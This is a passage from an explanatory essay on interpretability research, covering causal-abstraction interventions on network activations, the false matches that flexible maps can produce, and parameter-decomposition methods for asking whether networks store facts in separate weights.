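| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The small networks store a symbol's position in the length of a vector. In a decimal number, the digit 7 adds 70 in one place and 7 in the next. Similarly, each symbol adds its own vector to the network's state, and the scale of that vector depends on the symbol's position. To change the symbol at position j from A to B, the experimenters computed

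h_new = h + s_j × (e_B − e_A),

where e_A and e_B are learned vectors for the two symbols and s_j is the scale for position j. The same directions serve every position, so no subspace holds the symbol at just one of them.

Csordás and colleagues found that DAS succeeded on equally small networks that don't receive their own previous output as input, so small size alone doesn't explain why it failed on the smallest networks in the main experiment. In those networks, an experimenter can usually change one symbol without changing the others, but an experimenter who searched only linear maps would conclude that the symbols have no separate vehicles.

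### How a linear map can join unrelated contents

Linear maps can produce false matches, which makes it harder to accept that they also miss some contents. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a rule that English doesn't have, in which a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

Suppose one coordinate of a layer records gender, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and later layers don't use it to select a verb. A second coordinate is −1 for singular subjects, and the network writes "are" whenever this coordinate is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so the network writes "is" after both.

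An experimenter uses an invertible linear map to re-describe each state by its gender coordinate and its number coordinate minus its gender coordinate. "The man" becomes (−1, 0) and "the woman" becomes (1, −2). If she gives "the man" the gender coordinate of "the woman", she gets (1, 0), which is (1, 1) in the original coordinates. The network writes "are", as the made-up rule predicts, although gender never affects the verb when the network runs normally.

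A rotation is more limited, because a swap along a tilted direction can turn at most half of the difference in gender into a change in number. The difference here is 2, so the number coordinate can rise only from −1 to 0, which is the threshold for changing the output. If the difference were 4, the number coordinate could rise to 1.

Sutter and colleagues prove a general result for linear maps. One direction has to separate inputs that have a property from inputs that lack it, and movement along another has to change the output as the algorithm predicts. Suppose the map turns each unit of difference along the separating direction into k units of movement along the other, which they call the steering direction. Then k has to be large enough to carry a state past the point where the output changes, but small enough that ordinary variation among inputs of one kind doesn't do the same. A suitable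 k exists if

gap / spread > (furthest + threshold) / (2 × margin).

The threshold is how far from zero a state must be along the steering direction to determine the output. The gap is the distance from that threshold to the nearest normal state, and "furthest" is the distance from zero to the furthest normal state. The spread is the largest difference between inputs of the same kind along the separating direction, and the margin is how far both kinds stay from zero along it. The condition doesn't require the network to connect the two directions. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version for rotations, with stricter conditions.

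One experiment tested the gender rule on a version of Pythia with 1 billion parameters. It rotated the activations, applied a free linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and swapped one of them. These swaps strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. Swaps that used only a rotation had a less consistent effect.

Nobody would conclude that Pythia follows this rule, since it doesn't normally write "the woman are". The carry in addition is harder to judge, because a model that adds correctly might well compute a carry. Rotations had failed to isolate the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, but Sutter and colleagues' swaps succeeded with the slightly richer map.

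To see what the map had found, the researchers moved the model's state to many points on the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along the perpendicular diagonal, and all the ordinary problems lay between the places where it changed. In a comparison case, where a subject's number does control the verb, singular subjects lay in the region for singular verbs and plural subjects in the region for plural verbs.

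Removing the plane from Llama's activations lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at 99.1 on average. Sutter and colleagues point out that other components might compensate for the loss, so the model may normally use the plane. They add that the model might represent the carry in a non-linear form.

The misleading swaps that Makelov and colleagues described relied on a direction that is inactive on normal inputs. Here both directions may be active, and the model may often reach the altered state from other inputs. A penalty on unnatural states could therefore miss the problem.

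The theorem about unrestricted maps doesn't apply when the search is limited to linear maps, and a linear search can fail, as the experiments with hierarchical equality showed. But this limit doesn't answer the objection in principle, because a linear search can still succeed by connecting two contents that the network keeps separate.

### A price for complicated maps

An experimenter could allow complicated maps but require more evidence when using them. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, since a powerful probe can memorize its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe of the same kind on arbitrary labels, such as a random label for every word. If the first probe reaches 95 percent accuracy on real grammatical labels and the second reaches 90 percent on random ones, most of the first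 probe's success may come from its own capacity to learn. The difference between the scores, here 5 points, is the probe's selectivity.

Arora and colleagues (2024) applied this method to interventions in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, as Sutter and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on non-linear maps. An intervention has to change the output, so it needs a different kind of control from a probe. Suppose a swap changes "is" to "are" when the source has a plural subject. The experimenter could keep the same sentences and train another swap to make the model write "dog" for singular subjects and "give" for plural ones. If this works just as well, the original success is little evidence of which outputs the network itself connects to number.

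But a high control score doesn't show that the original result was false. The control swap may use the network's real vehicle for number to tell the sentences apart, and add only the connection to "dog" and "give". A low control score can also make a false result look true. A network that has learned English has a direction that controls verb number, but it may have no equally convenient direction for "dog" and "give", so the made-up gender rule might score far above the control. The best control would use outputs that the network can produce as easily as the real ones.

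Another way to penalize complexity is to count the bits needed to describe the map. Voita and Titov (2020) did this for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. For interventions, one would add the length of the map's description to the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 swaps each have a "yes" or "no" answer, and the two answers are equally common. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. A map that takes 200 bits to describe and is wrong 1 percent of the time needs about 81 more bits for corrections, or 281 in all. A lookup table makes no mistakes, but its description takes 1,000 bits, so it is no better than the list.

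Geiger and colleagues give a reason beyond convenience to prefer short descriptions. Evidence suggests that people and artificial networks both learn in ways that favor compressible solutions. If so, a network is more likely to have learned a short algorithm than a long one.

It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize a map for its complexity. The number of bits depends on the language used to describe the map, and a language that makes rotations short may make a magnitude code long. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) avoided choosing a single penalty by reporting how accuracy rises with complexity, but someone still has to decide which point on the curve is evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues say that researchers never settled this debate for probes. They advise using linear maps for contents that an experimenter has reason to think are linear, and otherwise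 examining the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

A penalty on complexity makes the search less likely to select a lookup table, so it should lower the rate of false positives. It does much less to prevent the match with the gender rule, because the map that produced that match is only slightly more complicated than a rotation.

### What to compare a success with

If a search succeeds equally well on a network with random weights, its success is not evidence about what training produced. This comparison revealed the problem with the flexible maps that matched untrained language models perfectly. It is less useful for measuring trained models, because training can also make a false match harder to find.

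Non-linear maps matched the two smallest Pythia models, which never learn the name task, less well after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training may concentrate these models' activations in a few directions, which would make it harder for the map to recover the information it needs. The score of one map on the largest model also dipped at about step 1,000, when the model may predict words mostly from how common they are and largely ignore the context. In both cases, the score seems to depend on how easily the map can recover the input, whether or not the model can do the task. A trained model can therefore score below an untrained one without this telling us much about its contents.

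Trying arbitrary algorithms on the trained network is a stricter comparison than trying them on an untrained one. In one further experiment in *Parasite Features*, the map used the direction that separates problems with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10. In another, it made a review's sentiment depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. Training created any steering direction that these false matches used, so an untrained network might not support them at all.

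An experimenter could estimate how often her search succeeds when it shouldn't by trying it on many arbitrary algorithms. She would have to choose them before seeing the results and make them about as complicated as her real hypothesis. The estimate would still be an average, so she couldn't use it to determine whether the one algorithm she cares about is a false match. Some of the arbitrary algorithms might also actually describe the network.

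*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing the effect of copying a learned part of a state from the source with the effect of copying the whole state. Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect can't come from a training objective. DAS often has a larger effect than copying the whole state, and its typical score on *CausalGym* is two to three times as high.

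Copying part of the state can change the output more than copying all of it if the rest of the state has the opposite effect. Suppose the output is the first activation plus twice the second, and going from base to source raises the first activation by 3 and lowers the second by 1. Copying both raises the output by 3 − 2 = 1, while copying only the first raises it by 3. Copying only the component along the direction with the largest effect, roughly (0.92, 0.38), raises it by about 4. A search that rewards larger effects will tend to find that direction regardless of what it represents.

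Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as they do exactly in this example. In a test on movie reviews, DAS moved a small language model's answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. They then trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Across fourteen models, this brought the two effects close together at the last state before the output. In earlier layers, DAS had effects at some places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

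By this standard, the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 looks suspicious, because copying the whole MLP vector did not have the same effect.

However, an excess isn't always a fault. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, copying only the units for the first pair can change the answer to "no", as the algorithm predicts, when copying the whole first hidden layer would leave it at "yes". The rest of the layer pushes the answer back because it carries a different content. Tanyel and Ayvaz's standard suits tasks like theirs, in which the algorithm predicts the source's own answer. The whole state is the wrong reference when the algorithm predicts an answer that neither input would give.

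Comparisons like these measure how much of a result might come from the search itself. They are among the most practical ways to catch false positives, but none of them resolves the objection in principle.

### Success on new inputs

A lookup table gives no output for inputs that aren't in it, so testing a map on new inputs would detect the lookup table in the theorem. Testing on new names did expose the false matches with an untrained Pythia model. A more ambitious test is to use a vehicle found on familiar inputs to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar ones.

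Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this on five tasks, including the price task, the name task and facts from RAVEL, to predict whether a language model's answer would be right. For the price task, they kept the question the same but replaced dollars with lira. For the name task, they used names from other languages. Changes like these made the models less accurate, although the right procedure stayed the same.

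They first used DAS, on familiar inputs, to find the subspace for a variable in an algorithm that earlier work had supported. One of their two methods, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

1. The experimenter runs the model on the new question and records its answer.
2. She copies the variable's subspace from that run into the model's runs on several familiar questions that it answers correctly.
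3. She measures how probable the recorded answer becomes, averaged over those familiar questions.

If the variable alone determines the answer, it should produce the same answer whichever familiar question supplies the rest of the state. A high average suggests that the model handled the new question by its usual procedure, so its answer is probably right, while a low average suggests that it reached the answer some other way. The other method, value probing, measures how clearly the subspace takes one of the variable's possible values.

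Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with probes on activations not chosen for any causal role. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50 percent. On familiar inputs, the new methods did about as well as the model's confidence or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods.

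This is good evidence that the subspaces have something to do with how the models solve these tasks, since there is no obvious reason why an accidental direction would predict mistakes on questions about lira. It is weaker evidence that each subspace carries a single content, because a subspace that mixed two relevant contents might predict mistakes just as well. Counterfactual simulation could also give a wrong prediction when a model computes the variable in the usual place but gets its value wrong, because the wrong answer would then follow reliably from the swapped subspace.

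A small example shows how much can depend on the range of inputs. A network has two inputs. Its output copies the first input through a middle unit, and the second input has no effect. The two inputs are always equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1). We compare the network with an algorithm in which one input variable determines a middle variable, which determines the output. We pair the algorithm's input with the network's second input, its middle variable with the middle unit, and its output with the network's output.

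Every test on these inputs succeeds. If we set the middle unit to 1 on the input (0, 0), both the network and the algorithm output 1. But the second input causes the algorithm's output, not the network's. On the input (1, 0), the algorithm outputs 0 and the network outputs 1.

One reply is that the claim should be restricted to cases where the two inputs are equal. All its predictions would then be correct, but the second input still wouldn't be a cause. Testing (1, 0) only revealed that the description of the mechanism was already false.

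No finite set of new inputs can settle the matter either. For any network and any list of test inputs, we can imagine a second network that behaves identically on the list but gives the first network's output plus 1 on every other input. An algorithm that matches one network on the list will also match the other. To expect the match to hold beyond the list, we have to assume that the network treats untested inputs the way it treats tested ones. New inputs can still eliminate many false matches, and the more they differ from the training examples, the more they eliminate.

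### Vehicles native to the network

The philosopher Nicholas Shea includes such an assumption in his account of representation. As Geiger and colleagues report his view, we are justified in saying that a system has certain representations only if they play a central role in how it generalizes. Geiger and colleagues think this is sensible when we want to predict what a system will do in new cases. They expect an algorithm to predict those cases well if its vehicles are "native to how the system works", and poorly if they are foreign to it.

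Suppose, for example, that a network doing the hierarchical equality task has a separate vehicle for whether the second pair matches, and that arrows now appear in that pair. Two kinds of arrow make four possible pairs. Once the network learns whether each of these matches, it can combine the result with any of the four possible first pairs, so learning four cases gives it the right answer in sixteen. A network that computed the final answer from all four items at once might have to learn the sixteen cases one by one. If the first network does generalize this way, its separate vehicle explains why.

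The circuit that an experimenter had to rewire seems to fail this requirement. No part of it registers whether the second pair matches until she intervenes, so it can't learn about arrows by learning to set that part correctly. But if something upstream converted the arrows into the circuit's usual zeros and ones, the circuit would answer correctly too. Success on new inputs alone would then not distinguish it from the hand-built network, and we would have to look at how each of them learns. Geiger and colleagues agree that their notion of implementation is not enough here, because it doesn't cover learning.

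They suggest that native vehicles might justify linear maps, if networks of a certain kind actually use linear codes. The right restriction could then differ between brains and artificial networks, or between kinds of artificial network. In the recurrent networks that repeat sequences, interventions on magnitude worked in the largest network as well as in the smallest, although the largest also had a separate subspace for each position. So a successful intervention doesn't show which code is native.

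Csordás and colleagues found better evidence in the gates, the numbers that control how much of each new symbol enters the network's state. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates of different units close sharply at different positions, so each position has its own units. In a network with 64 units, all the gates close gradually and together, so each later symbol enters at a smaller scale. In the gates, the experimenters could see the network writing the content in the form their intervention assumed.

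The plots of Llama's carry provide a similar check on the output side. If a vehicle is native, the states that normal inputs produce should already lie where the network gives the corresponding outputs, as they did for singular and plural subjects. Neither check requires assuming that the code is linear, but both are harder when many components write to a vehicle or when its effect appears only several steps later.

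Requiring native vehicles, meaning states that the network itself produces and uses, comes closest to answering the objection in principle, because it excludes by definition any vehicle that exists only in the experimenter's map. But this requirement partly restates the question. To apply it, we need to know which states the network produces and uses, and every test for this has false positives and false negatives.

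Shea's version may also be too strict for separate encoding. Suppose a network has memorized one exception to a rule and stores it in a vehicle that an experimenter can change without affecting anything else. The exception would contribute nothing to how the network generalizes, but it would still have its own vehicle.

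## Do interventions on activations show what is stored in the weights?

A memorized exception stays in a network's weights whether or not the network is using it. An interchange intervention changes activations during a run and leaves the weights unchanged. Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 argument was about stored propositions, so even a perfect score in an interchange experiment does not answer it directly.

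### What a swap leaves in place

Suppose an experimenter replaces the activation for Paris in a language model's country subspace with the activation for Tokyo, and the model answers that Paris is in Japan. This is evidence that the model computes a city's country and keeps the result in that subspace. Without the swap, the model still answers "France", so the experimenter has not removed that fact from the weights. She has not found the weights that hold it either. The same subspace carries the country for every city, whether or not the weights store each city's country separately.

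Two networks could both decide whether two digits match but use different weights to do it. One uses the two units of the hand-built equality network, with the same four weights for every pair. The other has a separate unit for each of the hundred possible pairs, and the units for matching pairs connect to a unit for "same". Swapping the state for "same" has the same effect on the answer in both networks. But in the second, an experimenter can cut one connection so that 3 and 3 no longer count as the same, without changing the other ninety-nine answers. In the first, any change to the four weights that upsets 3 and 3 also upsets 1 and 1, because the activations for 3 and 3 are three times those for 1 and 1.

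### Changing one sentence out of sixteen

To test whether Network A stores "Dogs have fur" separately, we would need to find a change to its weights and biases that alters the answer to that sentence and leaves the other fifteen answers alone. But Network A has 73 weights and biases and only sixteen answers, so retraining could probably produce such a change whatever the network stores. Retraining could probably also alter any group of answers without affecting the rest, such as "Dogs have fur" together with "Fish have gills", so we can't learn from such a change which sentences the network stores separately.

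The invented network with four weights shows how a fitted change can mislead. Its weights are ¾, ¼, ¼ and −¼, and it stores three sentences. Subtracting a quarter of the second sentence's code deletes that sentence. But so does subtracting ½ from the third weight and adding ½ to the fourth:

| Input | Original output | After subtracting the stored pattern | After the fitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
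| First sentence (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second sentence (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third sentence (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A sentence never stored (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two changes were indistinguishable on the three stored sentences. The last row shows that the fitted change also inserted a sentence that the network had never stored.

Network A allows a similar check, because its sixteen input digits have 65,536 combinations and training used only sixteen of them. A change that removes only "Dogs have fur" should not make the network accept "Cats have scales". Some side effects would be legitimate, however, because Network A generalizes. It might still accept "Dogs have fur" after losing whatever it had stored for that sentence, because it accepts similar ones. It would be useful to compare the changed network with networks trained on only the other fifteen sentences.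 If removing a part of Network A made it give roughly the same answers as those networks, including on unfamiliar sentences, that part would appear to be what training on "Dogs have fur" had contributed.

### Replacing a function instead of a value

Causal abstraction can express this kind of change, but not with interventions that only fix the values of variables. An algorithm for Network A could have one variable for the animal, one for the property, and a third, T, for whether the sentence is true. The function for T is a table with sixteen entries. Holding T at "false" would make the algorithm reject every sentence. To change one stored sentence, we have to replace the table with one that differs in a single entry.

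The theory that Geiger and colleagues developed covers such replacements. An intervention in it may give a variable a new function instead of a constant, and the new function may be built from the old one. (A swap in DAS is an example. The new function computes the usual activations and then alters part of them.) On the network's side, the corresponding intervention changes the weights from W to W + Δ. If a sentence s has its own vehicle in the weights, there should be a change Δ_s such that, for every sentence x,

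Answer(W + Δ_s, x) = F_s(x),

where F_s is the table with only the entry for s changed.

This test is much harder to pass by fitting if the experimenter combines the changes. Suppose she finds one change for each of the sixteen sentences, which gives her 16 × 73 = 1,168 fitted numbers. She can apply the changes in 65,536 combinations, each with sixteen answers, and the algorithm implies what all of these answers, about a million, should be. If she fitted each change alone, nearly all of those predictions could be wrong. They are all correct in the network with four weights, but two changes that work separately may well interfere with each other in Network A, because it has overlapping codes and a hidden layer.

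### Can a stored sentence explain an answer anyway?

Even if Network A failed this test, it might still be right to say that it accepted "Dogs have fur" because it had stored that dogs have fur. Superposition makes this explanation difficult, because the weights that help with this sentence also help with the others. Distribution alone would not be a problem. If the sentence were spread over ten weights that did nothing else, we could treat those ten weights as one part.

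But superposition rules out only explanations that have to point to a separate part. A variant of Andy Clark's test instead compares what the network would have answered without different pieces of stored information. Network A would have answered differently if it had not stored that dogs have fur, but would have given the same answer if it had not stored that fish have gills. This explanation would be empty if "has stored that dogs have fur" meant only "accepts 'Dogs have fur'", but it is informative if the stored information also helps us predict other things, such as how the network will respond to a new animal whose code resembles that of dogs.

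The comparison needs a definite alternative, though. The table above has two networks that lack the second sentence, and they differ on the fourth, so we would have to say which one counts as the original network without the second sentence. Even if we could, two sentences might each explain their own answers even though removing one from the weights would always disturb the other. So this is a good defense of explanations that appeal to stored information, but it doesn't establish separate encoding.

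### Splitting the weights before naming any content

Researchers using parameter decomposition first look for separate parts of the weights and then investigate what those parts do. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They imagine a network that uses a single mechanism to store the knowledge that the sky is blue. The mechanism may be spread across many neurons and layers, but they expect it to form one vector in parameter space, which has a dimension for every weight. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output when the network uses this fact, but removing the vector should make no difference on other inputs. This is the sort of covert encoding that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their case.

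APD writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which has a value for every weight. It learns them as follows:

1. The computer runs the network on a batch of inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects each output.
2. It keeps only the components with the largest estimated effects, adds them up, and runs the network again with these weights alone.
3. It adjusts the components so that this reduced network reproduces the original output, while all the components together still add up to the original weights.
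4. It also penalizes components that use more directions or layers than necessary, and repeats the process on new inputs.

The aim is the shortest description of what the network uses on each input. If there are C components, the ideal cost for one input is

Cost = the sum, over the components in use, of (log₂ C + α × rank).

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify which component is in use. The rank is the number of independent directions that a component's weight matrices read from, summed over layers, and α is the number of bits used for each direction.

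Requiring components to sum to the network's weights is a weak constraint. Braun and colleagues describe a set that meets it with unrelated networks, each an expert on one task, plus one component that makes up the difference. For any input, one expert is enough to reproduce the output. To exclude such sets, they require that an experimenter can remove the unused components partly or wholly, in any combination, without changing the output. The set of experts would fail this test because leaving half of them in place would change the output. APD only estimates whether a decomposition passes, because there are too many combinations to check.

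Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose correct components they could work out in advance. One was the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that passes five properties through two dimensions. APD found one component for each property, and these components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11 percent too short. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 hidden units, and APD found a component for each function. Removing half of the components barely changed the output if the ones for the active inputs remained, but greatly increased the error otherwise. Some components also carried part of a second function, and this happened more often when the same task was spread over two layers.

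The method was hard to use. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, the results depended on careful tuning, and the experimenter had to guess how many components each input needed.

### Removing pieces at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoided that guess. They divided each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction in a layer and writes to one direction in the next. For every piece, a small auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. During training, the computer multiplies the piece by

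m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays whole, while a piece with an importance of 0 may shrink to any fraction of itself. Training keeps the output close to the original and pushes the importances down. A piece can therefore keep a low importance only if the network does without it in many random combinations.

On the network with five properties, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method up to twenty pieces. It used five. Their directions were right, and their lengths were correct to within about 1 percent. The method also worked in a case where APD had failed, in which an added layer passes on its two inputs unchanged. There it found two pieces that the network nearly always uses together, and did not divide them further.

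The two methods gave different results for the weights leaving the hidden units of the network with 100 functions. APD had found about one component per function, while the new method found 50 pieces that always work together, in effect a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor guess about the number of components. But when they set the penalty on importance too high, their own method also split these weights into roughly one piece per function. They had reason to reject that result because the reconstruction of the output got worse. In an ideal case without noise or interference, they expect any penalty above zero to favor the right decomposition.

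Unlike Network A, none of these toy networks had to store arbitrary facts about overlapping subjects. Language models do, and in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a newer version of the method to one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Besides removing supposedly unimportant pieces at random, this version searches for the removal that does the most damage. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were ever used, and an average token needed 205.

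When the experimenters varied the number of pieces allowed from half to four times that of their main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. This is good evidence that the method does not simply divide the weights as finely as the limit allows.

The reconstruction was much less impressive. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. The harder search also found damaging removals, with the output's divergence from the original reaching 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. So some combinations of the pieces marked as unimportant cannot be removed without damaging the output, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness might not be desirable.

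Some of the pieces have identifiable functions. Removing one piece of the attention weights in the second layer greatly reduced the model's attention to recent tokens, while removing most other pieces of the same matrix had little effect. That piece was spread over several attention heads, so a part of the weights can be distributed and still be removed separately. As a proof of concept, the part of the model involved in predicting emotions was also edited by hand.

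However, attending to recent tokens is something the model does, so it would be odd to call it a stored proposition. Braun and colleagues had already said that components are better understood as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" than as representations of properties. A single step might help retrieve facts about hundreds of cities, so finding that the step has its own vehicle would not show that any of those facts has one.

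Work on larger models has added other constraints. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed weights in Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times as large. They tie each piece to the activation features it reads or writes, because they say parameter decompositions are otherwise not unique. Any arbitrariness in those features could then carry over to the decomposition. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by recovering only the pieces that process inputs the experimenter chooses and leaving everything else in one large component.

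### Does the criterion decide how many contents there are?

An experimenter who uses parameter decomposition does not supply an algorithm, so she can't fit the pieces to the contents she hopes to find. This avoids the objection in its original form, but she still chooses what counts as simple, and that choice can determine whether she finds one vehicle or two.

In APD's ideal cost, α controls whether two pieces count as one component or two. Suppose two rank-one pieces are needed equally often and there are 1,024 components, so that naming one takes 10 bits. If the pieces are separate components, each adds 10 + α to the total whenever it is used. If they are merged, the single component adds 10 + 2α whenever either piece is needed. Merging gives the lower total when each piece is needed on more than 50 percent of the occasions when the other is, if α is 5, or more than 80 percent, if α is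 20. Two pieces that overlap 60 percent of the time therefore count as one component at the first setting and two at the second. At α = 0, everything merges and the method returns the whole network. But how often each piece is needed doesn't depend on α, so a division that appeared across a wide range of settings would be better evidence than one that appeared at a single setting.

The network with four weights raises a different problem. Its weights form one row, which has rank one. Whether we treat the row as a single component or divide it into the three stored patterns, every sentence needs one component of rank one, but naming that component takes more bits if we divide the row. The single component therefore gives the shorter description, even though an experimenter can delete each sentence separately.

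Bushnaq et al. (2026) noticed that a rank-one piece can combine unrelated mechanisms in this way, and they added a penalty on pieces that many inputs need. For a piece with an importance of 1 on n inputs, the penalty is log₂(1 + n) on each of them. If each of the three sentences is presented once, the penalty per sentence is 2 for the undivided row and 1 for the three patterns, so the new criterion favors the division.

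Unfortunately, this criterion also favors dividing a network with weights 1, 0, 0 and 0, which just copies its first input. The network outputs 1 for all three sentences because their codes all begin with 1. Its weights are also the sum of a quarter of each of the four codes in the table. When the weights are divided this way, each sentence needs only its own pattern, since the others contribute zero, and the penalty again falls from 2 to 1. The criterion therefore makes a single copying rule look like separately stored sentences. Including the input (1, 0, 0, 0) would count against the division, because that input needs all four patterns at once. So the result depends on the experimenter's choice of inputs as well as her choice of penalty.

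After finding the pieces, a researcher still has to work out what they do. Bushnaq and colleagues label pieces partly by the inputs that activate them, but their automated labels missed that two pieces tend to respond just after the first token of a sequence. Such labels rest on correlations, as a probe's predictions do, so they need to be tested with interventions that could show them to be wrong.

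Decomposing Network A's weights might yield a separate piece that the network needs for each of the sixteen sentences. If removing combinations of these pieces also had the predicted effects, the network would have the covert encoding that Ramsey and colleagues discuss. The decomposition might instead yield one piece that helps with fur for both dogs and cats, and another that helps with several properties of fish. The weights would then have separate parts, but none would correspond to "Dogs have fur" alone.
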